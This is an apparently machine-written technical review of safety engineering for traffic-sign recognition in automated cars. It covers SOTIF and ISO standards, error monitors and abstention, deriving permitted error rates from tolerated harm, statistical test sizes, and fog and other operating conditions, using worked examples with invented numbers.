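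Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is a branch of safety engineering. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that its standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function isn't good enough for the situation. A typical case is a working camera that can't see a sign through fog. The remedies under the standard include better sensors, redundancy and fail-safe reactions.

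*Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF*, from Mercedes-Benz and the university in Kaiserslautern, reports that its detector handles all the error types considered and performs better than existing monitors. This comparison shows which monitor to prefer, but a carmaker also needs to know how many misread signs the monitor misses and how many correct readings it rejects, with separate figures for fog, glare and occlusion.

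A more general monitor, SPROUT, combines several signs that a classifier may be wrong. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes nine measures for it, including how evenly the classifier spreads its confidence over the classes and whether other classifiers agree with it. A separate classifier learns from past cases which combinations of these values usually accompany an error, then accepts or rejects each prediction. SPROUT was tested on tabular data and on images of everyday objects, flowers, food and faces, but not on traffic signs.

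Detectors and wrappers that judge readings cannot catch a sign that the sign detector misses, because there is no reading to judge. Mishra and colleagues found missed signs to be the main problem on an unlit road, and a monitor on the classifier would not have flagged them. A measurement of fog or darkness can still indicate that the car may be missing signs, but not where they are.

### The cost of abstaining

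When a system rejects a doubtful reading, it abstains, reporting no limit instead of a possibly wrong one. Abstaining never corrects a wrong reading, and Khokhar and colleagues stress that a monitor can only lower the share of correct readings that reach the rest of the system. They therefore measure the remaining errors and the rejections together. Suppose a car passes 1,000 signs and its classifier misreads 20 of them. The invented numbers below show how errors and rejections are linked.

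| Monitor | Wrong readings passed on | Correct readings passed on | Readings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 980 | 0 |
| Lenient | 5 | 960 | 35 |
| Strict | 1 | 680 | 319 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

A monitor that rejects every reading would score best if only errors were counted, but it would be useless on the road. The strict monitor also rejects too many correct readings, since only 19 of its 319 rejections concern real errors. A driver who sees a blank display at every third sign will stop looking at it.

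In the study by Groß and colleagues, a car that accepted only readings in the safest group, with an error rate of at most 0.72 per cent, would reject the other 34.1 per cent of cases. Each case is a single moment of an approach, so the car might still accept the sign in a later frame. Khokhar and colleagues argue that sign recognition can tolerate occasional rejections for this reason, provided that a correct reading arrives early enough. For the stop sign at 50 km/h, a rejection at 80 m does no harm if the system accepts a reading at 60 m. Once the car is closer than 46 m, it has to brake harder or do something else.

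When the system is too uncertain to report a sign, the consequences depend on what the car does next. A car that only informs its driver can leave the display blank. An automated car could use the limit from the map, slow down as a precaution, or ask a person to take over. Slowing down for a sign that turns out to read 100 can surprise the drivers behind. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example of an emergency brake that stops the car for every object its laser senses, which would protect pedestrians but make the car much less usable.

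Rejections also cluster in certain conditions. If fog covers 3 per cent of journeys, a monitor that rejects 3 per cent of all readings may be rejecting every sign in fog and none in clear weather. Its average rejection rate would be the same if it rejected signs at random, but it could then still read most signs in fog. Carmakers therefore have to state rejection rates for each condition, as they do error rates, and count a condition in which the system nearly always abstains as outside its operational design domain.

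## From a safety requirement to a permitted error rate

The same missed sign can be harmless in a car that only informs its driver but dangerous in an automated one, so safety engineers start from the harm and work back to the classifier's permitted error rate. Most of the numbers they need for this describe roads, other safeguards and the risk people accept, rather than image recognition.

### From the hazard to the classifier

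One hazard is that an automated car enters a junction without stopping while another vehicle has priority. An acceptance criterion sets the tolerated rate of harm from this hazard, such as one injury in ten million hours of driving. This leads to a safety requirement that the vehicle stop at stop signs in all but a stated share of encounters. Part of that share is for classifier errors, and the rest covers everything else that can fail, such as the brakes or the software that plans the car's path.

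Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW worked down this chain for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. For hazards that arise in brief situations, they multiply four numbers:

injuries per hour = situations per hour × chance of wrong behaviour × chance of a collision × chance of an injury

Engineers first assume that the car always behaves wrongly in a given situation. If the resulting rate of harm is still a small fraction of the tolerated rate, they can accept the hazard as it is. Otherwise they can change the product so that the situation becomes rarer or less harmful, or write a safety requirement that limits the chance of wrong behaviour. BMW's system drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where stop signs hardly matter, but a car for city streets needs the safety requirement.

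Only some acceptance criteria set a numerical limit on risk. "As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) sets no fixed limit and requires developers to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would take unreasonable effort. Minimum endogenous mortality sets a limit by allowing a technical system to add only a little to the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. Positive risk balance requires the automated car to cause less harm than human drivers.

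Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, recommend combining ALARP with a numerical limit because a limit can be easy to meet. A warning that often fails to appear may still be better than no warning, so its permitted error rate can be high. With only a limit, developers could stop once they met it, whereas ALARP also requires them to remove any faults they can with reasonable effort. This combination suits a speed-limit display.

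### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning hardware faults and software mistakes, such as a programming error that swaps the labels of two signs. Engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how well people can control it and how severe the harm would be. Tables in the standard convert these ratings into an integrity level from A to D, or show that ordinary quality management is enough. A higher level requires more rigorous development and testing, but it doesn't set how many signs the car may misread.

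Werling and colleagues see a deeper problem with applying ISO 26262 to perception. Under the standard, developers resolve every error they find, but intensive testing of a perception system will always reveal more. The standard also assumes that the intended function is safe, so if nobody has specified that the car should slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed does not count as a malfunction.

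ISO 21448 covers functions that aren't good enough even though nothing has broken. Burton writes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) that the standard requires quantitative acceptance criteria and validation targets, which are test values developers can use to argue that the criteria are met. Developers can then divide these among subsystems such as perception. Werling and colleagues find the standard vague on how to do this for automated cars, and it merely mentions the statistical methods they consider essential.

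ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to machine learning. It covers training data, safety analysis, testing and monitoring on the road, and includes a method for deriving safety requirements. Developers derive them from, among other things, the requirements already allocated to the AI system, the range of inputs it will receive and the weaknesses found in operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). Ordinary software stays under ISO 26262 even inside an AI system, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). A fixed contrast correction would therefore come under ISO 26262, and the classifier that uses its output would come under ISO/PAS 8800.

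The newest standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), doesn't supply a permitted error rate either. Its introduction places hazard and risk analysis outside the document's scope, and explains that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Werling and colleagues object that the standard assumes somebody has already turned the limit for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. A developer who follows all three standards must still work out how many stop signs the classifier may miss.

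Older safety standards gave no failure rates for software because software in the same state always gives the same output for the same input, so it doesn't fail at random as a worn part does. A trained classifier that misreads an image of a stop sign will also misread that image the same way every time, but which images a car meets is a matter of chance. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, therefore defines a model's probability of failure as the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. On this definition, a classifier's error rate depends on where it is used, so the same classifier has a higher rate in a foggy valley than in a dry town.

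### A stop-sign recogniser with a target of 0.002

Kläs and colleagues, at a Fraunhofer institute in Kaiserslautern, show how developers could argue that a recogniser meets a numerical target. Their framework is an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. Their example is a component that decides whether an image contains a stop sign. A safety-related failure occurs when it reports no stop sign although there is one. The probability that this happens without a warning that the result may be wrong must be below 0.002, or 1 in 500, with 99.99 per cent confidence.

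In simplified notation, their limit on the probability is:

probability ≤ f × (1 − s − w) + s × (1 − g)

Here f is an upper limit, obtained from testing, on the failure rate, and s is the share of uses outside the conditions the developers designed and tested the component for. A monitor catches a share w of the failures while the car is driving, and the car recognises a share g of the out-of-scope uses. The second term assumes that the component always fails outside its scope, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything it wasn't designed for.

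Each row of the table adds one piece of evidence to those above it and gives the highest f that still meets the target. In the last row, that limit applies to the failure rate measured with the faulty labels.

| Evidence | Highest failure rate in testing |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of uses are out of scope | 0.0015 |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of failures | 0.0021 |
| The car recognises about half of out-of-scope uses | 0.0025 |
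| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.0015 |

For the first row, Kläs and colleagues assume a test with 100,000 images of stop signs on German public streets. The component must miss fewer than 149 of them. An error rate of 0.002 would allow 200 misses, but the confidence level requires a lower limit because a component could do well on the test by chance. The car leaves the scope covered by the test if, for instance, it crosses into France or Germany changes the design of its signs. Satellite positioning can detect the border crossing but not the design change.

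The monitor in the example catches 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5 per cent. Because there are so few failures, the developers can claim a catch rate of only 30 per cent at the required confidence. Even at that rate, the monitor raises the permitted failure rate by two fifths, which quantifies the benefit of an uncertainty estimate. Kläs and colleagues also recommend software that recognises unfamiliar images, but they wouldn't count it in the calculation because there is no representative set of unfamiliar images to test it on.

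Wrong labels greatly reduce the number of permitted misses because the calculation is based on the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a real failure. With testing as the only other evidence, a label error rate of 0.1 per cent lowers the limit from fewer than 149 misses to fewer than 64.

The test counts images rather than encounters, so if the 100,000 images came from only 1,000 approaches to stop signs, the real confidence would be much lower than 99.99 per cent. The framework would work equally well if it counted encounters, but the test would then need 100,000 of them.

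Kläs and colleagues use the 0.002 figure to illustrate their argument and don't derive it, so a carmaker has no reason to adopt it as a limit. They assume that a target exists for the whole safety function and that engineers can work out the component's share by fault tree analysis, which traces a hazard back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

### Deriving a rate from the tolerated harm

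The missing step can be worked through for the same stop-sign recogniser. All the inputs here are invented. Suppose the tolerated harm from missed stop signs is 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, or one in ten million hours. The car passes 5 stop signs an hour, and in 5 per cent of cases there is crossing traffic close enough to hit. Other safeguards, such as a map of stop junctions or automatic braking for crossing vehicles, fail to prevent the collision in 10 per cent of those cases. If every collision causes an injury, then:

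permitted error rate = 10⁻⁷ / (5 × 0.05 × 0.10) = 4 × 10⁻⁶

The recogniser may therefore miss 1 stop sign in 250,000 without a warning, or one every 50,000 hours of driving. If only one collision in four caused an injury, the permitted rate would be four times as high.

A target of 0.002 is 500 times this result. With the same roads and safeguards, the car would miss a stop sign without a warning once every 100 hours and injure someone about once every 20,000 hours. A target of 0.002 would be acceptable only if the other safeguards failed in at most 0.02 per cent of cases, instead of 10 per cent.

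The next table varies one input at a time over a range that is also invented.

| Input | Value used | Range | Permitted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated harm per hour | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Stop signs per hour | 5 | 10 to 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Cases with crossing traffic | 5% | 20% to 1% | 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cases in which other safeguards fail | 10% | 100% to 1% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

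Doubling any input either doubles or halves the result, but some inputs are more certain than others. A carmaker can count stop signs from maps and estimate crossing traffic from recorded drives, so the uncertainty in both should shrink with more data.

How much harm to tolerate is a decision that more data won't settle. Werling and colleagues use a limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour, which is close to 10⁻⁷, in an example with made-up accident figures. But that limit covers all hazards together. If missed stop signs were allotted only a twentieth of 10⁻⁷, the permitted error rate would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

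The failure rate of the other safeguards is the hardest to measure, because it has to be measured in cases where the recogniser has already failed. Fog that hides the stop sign may also hide the crossing car from the camera that should trigger emergency braking. If the safeguards fail in half of these cases instead of a tenth, the permitted rate drops from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁷. Werling and colleagues warn that the simple product can be inaccurate when several of its factors depend on the same condition. They recommend cautious estimates or a separate calculation for each group of conditions.

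A limit as low as 4 × 10⁻⁶ also changes which evidence matters in the framework of Kläs and colleagues. In their example, out-of-scope uses that the car doesn't recognise contribute about 0.00025, 63 times the whole permitted rate, so the argument would fail even for a classifier that never missed a German stop sign. The label errors, at 0.001, are 250 times the limit. A developer would have to check the labels far more thoroughly and find evidence that the classifier often still works outside its intended scope.

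This derivation covers only missed signs. Unnecessary stops need a separate limit, because a car that stops on an open road for a sign meant for a side street endangers the traffic behind it. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, make the same distinction for a system that brakes for pedestrians. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but Borg and colleagues judge that a driver has no chance to counteract sudden, unnecessary braking.

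### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose a recogniser passes a test without missing a single stop sign. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this happening in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than p, the developer needs a test long enough for this chance to fall to 5 per cent. For small p, that happens at

n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact factor is 2.996, as in the visibility formula, because both come from a fall to 5 per cent. A target of 0.002 needs 1,500 encounters without a failure, and 4 × 10⁻⁶ needs 750,000. At 5 stop signs an hour, the first test takes 300 hours of driving. The second takes 150,000 hours, or about six months for a hundred cars driving eight hours a day.

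These are minimum figures. A single failure raises the requirement from 750,000 encounters to about 1.2 million, and 99.99 per cent confidence without failures needs 2.3 million. The recogniser also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is exactly 4 × 10⁻⁶, it will complete 750,000 encounters without a failure only one time in 20. At a tenth of that rate, it passes about three times in four.

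Encounters must also be independent and representative. Driving past the same stop sign 750,000 times shows very little about other signs. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe how often each situation occurs on the road, so a measured failure rate only approximates the real one. A lower target requires a more exact estimate. Including a few too many or too few hidden stop signs in the test would hardly affect a decision about whether a system meets a target of 0.002, but could reverse the decision for a target of 4 × 10⁻⁶.

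Werling and colleagues call reliance on road tests alone the "approval trap", because proving that a reasonably safe system is safe would take a large fleet and many years. They propose building the car from redundant parts and testing the parts. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, laser and radar) detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Adding one imagined miss to each count, and two to the number of encounters, gives estimated failure rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

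A hundredfold saving depends entirely on errors being independent, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. Independence is also harder to achieve for signs than for pedestrians, since radar can't read a sign's face. For a stop sign, the nearest equivalent to radar would be a map combined with a stop-line detector, but snow can cover the line and the sign at the same time.

### From encounters to single images

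Classifier developers usually measure errors per image, so a limit per encounter must still be converted to a limit per image. Pai works through this for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. Losing the warning would be a minor failure because the pilots also watch for signs, and aviation rules allow minor failures at a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Using a fault tree and assuming two signs per flight, Pai reduces this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation for the component that detects the signs.

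The component examines 12 images and reports a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of them. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image has the same independent chance m of a miss, the chance of failure is the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of

C(12, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at m = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A detector that misses the sign in a tenth of its images could thus be part of a component that fails less than once in 5,000 operations. An earlier analysis of the same system, with a different formula and 5 detections instead of 6, had permitted 0.19.

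Errors in real image sequences are far from independent, as Groß and colleagues found, so this calculation makes a strict limit for road signs look easier to meet than it is. If the frames were independent, a recogniser using a majority vote over 15 of them could miss the stop sign in 7.5 per cent of frames and still meet the limit of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter. But if a branch or a patch of fog spoils every frame in just 1 approach in 1,000, the error rate is already 250 times that limit.

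Pai acknowledges that successive images aren't independent, and argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting a requirement but not for verifying that the detector meets it. A detector can meet the limit of 0.1 per image and still fail in one approach in ten, by missing every image in those approaches. The component therefore also has to meet the limit per taxi operation, in a final test on real sequences of images. By the rule of three, this takes 15,000 operations without a failure.

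Pai instead estimates that a test of 26,393 independent images is enough to measure the miss rate per image to within 0.012, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a larger error. The calculation does not cover robustness, which Pai leaves to future work. Pai suggests treating fog, dirt and other abnormal inputs as part of the operating conditions and giving them a share of the same permitted error rate.

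### What developers report

People who build perception systems describe this breakdown as necessary and very difficult. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 of them from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022, and nine in ten raised the subject. One described starting from a limit of one collision in a billion hours and dividing it among ever smaller parts of the system. Another thought this impossible for an automated vehicle, because no list of requirements could capture its behaviour, and expected to discover many requirements through road tests.

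Requirements become harder to set further down the chain from vehicle function to training data. One developer could roughly judge from the vehicle's function how accurate perception had to be, but not how precisely people had to label the training images. That depended on how the software worked, so the requirement passed through several teams and could get lost on the way. Another said that some clients specify a precision that cannot be reached with the data they supply. A third asked whether recognising 99 per cent of objects would be good enough, and whether perfect recall would make up for a precision of 50 per cent.

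One interviewee said their team uses several algorithms and sensors in parallel to get "reasonable requirements on every perception component". Werling and colleagues propose the same remedy, which in both cases depends on the assumption that the parts rarely fail together.

The participants kept their companies' targets confidential, so the interviews can't show how strict the limits in production cars are. Habibullah and colleagues recruited mainly through the Swedish car industry and their own contacts, and they finished more than two years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. That standard gives teams a common procedure for writing such requirements, but it doesn't cover risk analysis, so converting one collision in a billion hours into an error rate is probably still difficult.

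A published safety case shows how a team can settle on numbers without this derivation. SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system of Borg and colleagues, runs only in a simulator, and the team has made its software and safety documents public. Its recognition component must identify pedestrians with 93 per cent accuracy within 80 m and miss no more than 7 per cent within 50 m. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. The team adapted these requirements from an earlier paper on pedestrian crossings. An outside engineer can check whether SMIRK meets its limits, but can't calculate from them how many injuries per hour the team was prepared to tolerate.

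## From a permitted error rate to a tolerated range of conditions

Given a permitted error rate of 0.002, engineers can find the thickest fog in which a car can still rely on its sign recogniser. They measure the error rate in increasingly thick fog and note where it exceeds 0.002. The result is a tolerated range, such as visibility of 86 m or more, which a carmaker can compare with the weather where its cars will drive.

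### Reading the degradation curve backwards

Suppose a team drives past stop signs 5,000 times at each of five levels of fog. It counts how often the recogniser has not read the sign by the time the car is 46 m away, the reading distance at 50 km/h. The counts in the table are invented.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 46 m | Signs missed | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
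| 150 m | 40% | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
| 115 m | 30% | 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0013 |
| 86 m | 20% | 4 | 0.0008 | 0.0018 |
| 73 m | 15% | 9 | 0.0018 | 0.0031 |
| 60 m | 10% | 60 | 0.012 | 0.015 |

The team has to compare the last column with the permitted rate. At 73 m the observed rate is below 0.002, but the true rate could be as high as 0.0031. The thickest fog that passes therefore has a visibility of 86 m.

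The team could also measure how much contrast the recogniser needs and calculate the visibility from that. If the recogniser needs a share c of the contrast at the reading distance d, the fog model gives the lowest tolerated visibility as

V = d × ln(0.05) / ln(c)

With d = 46 m and c = 0.20, this gives 46 × 2.996 / 1.609, or about 86 m.

When errors are rare, the result depends on how the team calculates the upper limit. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) offers a template for arguing that a perception component is safe. The template adds a margin to the measured error rate m. At 99 per cent confidence, this margin is 2.58 × √(m(1 − m)/N) for N test images. If a test finds no errors, m and the margin are both 0, however short the test was. The rule of three instead gives an upper limit of 0.0006 for 5,000 encounters without an error.

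### Which levels of fog to test

A test can miss the limit if its fog is too thin. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See* (2026) compares two ways of adding fog to images given to general vision-language models. One is a widely used image effect with five levels of severity, and the other is fog with a known visibility in metres. Accuracy varied by 55.4 percentage points over the full range of visibility but by only 2.2 points over the five severities, so a team that tested only the severities would have found no limit. Median visibility fell from 110 m at the lowest severity to 55 m at the highest, and visibility at any one severity differed between images by a factor of six or more.

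The curve has a different shape for small flying drones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), about a third of the total loss in detection score occurred at the lightest level of fog and about 70 per cent by the third of ten levels. A straight line between the scores in clear air and in thick fog would have greatly overestimated the scores in light fog. Distant signs are also small and faint, so their curve may look more like this one, but only measurements could confirm that.

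Driving datasets with calibrated fog offer only a few levels. *FogDrive* (2026) provides visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. The recogniser in the example would pass at 100 m and fail at 50 m, so its developer could claim only a range of 100 m and above. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) uses artificial fog with visibilities of 75, 50 and 30 m because real datasets seldom record visibility. The recogniser would fail at all three levels, and the developer would learn only that the limit is above 75 m.

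### Speed and braking

A slower car can read a sign from closer, through less fog, and still brake in time. The next table uses the same 20 per cent contrast requirement, 1 s delay and 3 m/s² braking as before.

| Speed | Reading distance | Width of the sign at that distance | Lowest tolerated visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 20 m | 45 pixels | 37 m |
| 40 km/h | 32 m | 28 pixels | 59 m |
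| 50 km/h | 46 m | 20 pixels | 86 m |
| 80 km/h | 105 m | 9 pixels | 195 m |
| 100 km/h | 156 m | 6 pixels | 291 m |

A carmaker that wants to include fog with 60 m of visibility in the operational design domain could therefore limit the car to 40 km/h in such fog. France lowers its speed limit to 50 km/h when visibility is poor, according to *Vers un Système de Détection et Caractérisation par Caméra*. In this example, 50 km/h would be slow enough only if visibility were at least 86 m.

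The values for other speeds are less certain than the one for 50 km/h, because the 20 per cent requirement applies to a sign 20 pixels wide. At 30 km/h the sign is more than twice as wide, so the recogniser probably needs less contrast, which would make 37 m a cautious figure. At 100 km/h the sign is only 6 pixels wide, and the recogniser might not meet the permitted rate even in clear air. Engineers therefore need to measure errors against contrast and sign size together.

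Weather can also lengthen the reading distance. If a wet road reduces the car's deceleration to 2 m/s², the car must read the stop sign from 62 m at 50 km/h, and the lowest tolerated visibility rises from 86 to 116 m. Salay and colleagues point out that rain or snow in the air is more likely when the road is slippery, so a safety case shouldn't treat the two as independent.

### How an average hides a bad condition

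A recogniser that is useless in fog can still meet a target error rate measured over all weather. The numbers here are again invented.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Error rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Rain | 4% | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| Fog | 1% | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| All | 100% | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |

The average error rate of 0.0017 meets the target of 0.002, but the car misreads one sign in ten in fog. Only 1 per cent of encounters with signs happen in fog, yet they account for 60 per cent of the errors.

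Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, found a real case of this with a detector for people in street images. Over all conditions it found 65 per cent of 24,650 people, about the same share as on clear days. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 45 per cent, but even 45 per cent is well below the average. Herd and colleagues also simulated mistakenly filing results from clear days under foggy dawn. Even a few misfiled results made the detector look noticeably better in fog, because there were so few genuine ones.

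### A limit for each condition

One argument for setting a limit in every condition is that the average depends on where people drive. If the car in the example moved to a valley where 10 per cent of encounters are in fog and 86 per cent in clear weather, its average error rate would rise to 0.0106, more than five times the target. A recogniser that meets the limit separately in clear weather, rain and fog meets it in any mixture of them. Separate limits also protect people who live in foggy places, who gain little from the car working well elsewhere.

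The argument against separate limits is that the acceptance criterion limits total harm, and a rare condition may add little to that total. Salay and colleagues treat the limit as a risk budget that developers divide among conditions according to how often each occurs. Developers can then tolerate a higher error rate in fog if they make up for it in clear weather, where a given improvement may prevent more injuries. Separate limits also need more data. The 1,500 encounters needed for a target of 0.002 would all have to be in fog. A car that meets fog 1 per cent of the time would have to drive 30,000 hours to collect them, although a team can shorten the driving time by seeking out fog.

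*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) requires the track detector of a driverless regional train to reach a separate minimum score in each condition of its operational design domain. The minimum depends on how likely and how severe the condition is. The paper offers no general rule for setting these minimums and leaves them to a team of safety, AI and railway experts.

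Using both approaches seems better than using either alone. A carmaker could keep the average error rate below 0.002 and also require that the rate in any one condition not exceed, for instance, 0.01. The recogniser in the example would then fail because of fog, even though its average passes. Testing fog against the higher limit would take only about 300 encounters without an error, so the test would also be practical.

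Averages can mislead within a single condition too. If a team tests "visibility from 86 m upward" and most of its fog has visibility of 300 m or more, the overall result is weak evidence of performance at 86 m. The test has to include enough encounters close to the limit.

### Combinations of conditions

A recogniser can tolerate two conditions separately and fail when they occur together. Fog with 86 m of visibility leaves 20 per cent of the contrast at 46 m, which is just enough in the example. A thin film of dirt on the windscreen halves the contrast, which is harmless in clear air. Together they leave 10 per cent, and at that level the recogniser missed 60 of 5,000 signs.

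Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Four factors (such as fog, light, rain and dirt) at five levels each give 5⁴ = 625 combinations. With 1,500 encounters in each, the team needs about 940,000 encounters, which would take almost 190,000 hours of driving at 5 stop signs an hour. Even then, a recogniser whose true error rate was exactly at the limit everywhere would pass in about 31 of the 625 combinations by chance. To have 95 per cent confidence in all its results together, the team needs about 4,700 encounters in each combination, or 2.9 million in total.

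Some combinations of conditions hardly ever occur. Herd and colleagues had only one truck in fog at night in their data, and the detector missed it. They warn that a realistic operational design domain has dozens of factors, so many combinations would have almost no data, and they suggest grouping the factors in a hierarchy.

Engineers can also concentrate on the factors that matter most. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), fog density and the height of the sun affected object detection more than any other weather factor, so these two should be varied in finer steps than the others.

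A team could also reduce the number of tests by measuring the error rate against contrast and sign size instead of against each cause, because fog, veiling glare and a film of dirt all lower contrast. Five levels each of contrast and size would give 25 combinations, which would take 37,500 encounters to test. The team would still have to check that a sign at 20 per cent contrast is as readable in glare as in fog. It would also have to test darkness and occlusion separately, because darkness adds noise and occlusion hides digits, and these affect recognition differently from low contrast.

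### Deriving requirements by situation coverage

Situation coverage is a method for listing the combinations systematically. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cameras with degraded image quality. Experts list what can go wrong with the camera and sort the causes into five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, environment and interaction with the rest of the car. They then define a few states for each cause. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. They also record which causes tend to occur together, such as scratches and obstructions.

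The next step combines the states within each group and removes impossible combinations, which leaves 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24, or 252 in all. Each combination becomes part of a requirement that specifies what the component must do and under which conditions. For example, the stop-sign recogniser might have to read the sign by 46 m, within the permitted error rate, when the lens has a tolerable scratch and the camera is correctly aligned.

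Most of the reduction to 252 combinations comes from treating the five groups separately. Combining them all would give about 81 million combinations, whereas removing impossible combinations shortened only one of the five lists, from 144 to 108. As a result, the 252 combinations never pair causes from different groups, such as a scratched lens and poor light, although a scratch may matter most when oncoming headlamps shine into the camera. The list of environmental causes contains saturation, extreme temperature and low light but not fog or rain, which a carmaker would have to add.

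Shahbeigi and colleagues present this as a position paper that uses illustrative expert judgements and contains no measurements. The method helps engineers notice conditions they might have forgotten, but they still need a degradation curve to decide how deep a "tolerable" scratch may be. Testing all 252 combinations with 1,500 encounters each would take 378,000 encounters.

### Learning the conditions from errors

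Software can also learn from past errors which conditions make perception unreliable. Uncertainty wrappers do this with a decision tree. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used fuzzy rules, which allow a situation to belong to a group to varying degrees. They described 6,127 street images by eight features, including weather, time of day, brightness and contrast, and recorded whether an object detector made a mistake in each. Their software sorted the images into ten groups of similar conditions and linked each group to reliable or unreliable detection. A typical image represents each group, so an engineer can see what kind of scene the group covers.

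Two groups were unreliable, one of dark city streets on clear nights and one of city streets on overcast days. Salvi and colleagues used the result to write an operational design domain that excludes both, following ISO 34503, a standard for describing such domains. However, each exclusion gives a single set of values for brightness, contrast and clearness, so it doesn't show where the unreliable conditions begin, which is needed to set a tolerated range.

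Salvi and colleagues also tested the rules as a monitor that warns of likely errors on new images from within the domain. The monitor raised false alarms in only 1.4 per cent of the images, but it caught errors in just 1.8 per cent and let them pass in 39.7 per cent. A monitor that gave random warnings caught errors in 20 per cent and raised false alarms in 24 per cent. They counted a miss as hazardous if it could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. Their monitor caught none of these, though there were only about a dozen.

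They attribute the small benefit to the domain, which already excludes the worst conditions. That explanation is hard to accept because the detector still made mistakes in about two in five images, even if most were harmless. The rules make it easier to see why a condition is on the list, but the test doesn't show that a car is safe in the conditions that remain.

### Whether a target carries over to another condition

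Carmakers have far more data for clear weather than for rain, so it would help if a target met in clear weather also held in rain. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this with a detector that finds cars in lidar data, the distance measurements of a laser scanner. The detector rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the target limits the share of wrong detections among those it accepts, for example to 1 per cent. Patel and Jung chose the threshold on data from one condition and applied it unchanged in another. Their statistical test then showed that the target held, that it didn't, or that there were too few data to decide.

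With an error limit of 10 per cent, used only for exploration, thresholds chosen for near objects often failed for distant ones, and thresholds chosen in clear weather often failed in rain. In one comparison, the share of wrong detections rose from 9 per cent in clear weather to 17 per cent in rain. The uncertainty estimate separated right from wrong detections as well in rain as in clear weather, so a general quality score would not have revealed the problem. With the stricter limit of 1 per cent, no threshold clearly failed in rain, but every transferred threshold that met this limit did so by rejecting at least 71 per cent of the correct detections.

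These results come from counting every frame as independent, which Patel and Jung themselves consider unjustified. When they counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of 240 tests were conclusive. Showing that a threshold meets the 1 per cent limit takes at least 368 independent recordings, but the dataset with weather labels had only 24 in daylight rain.

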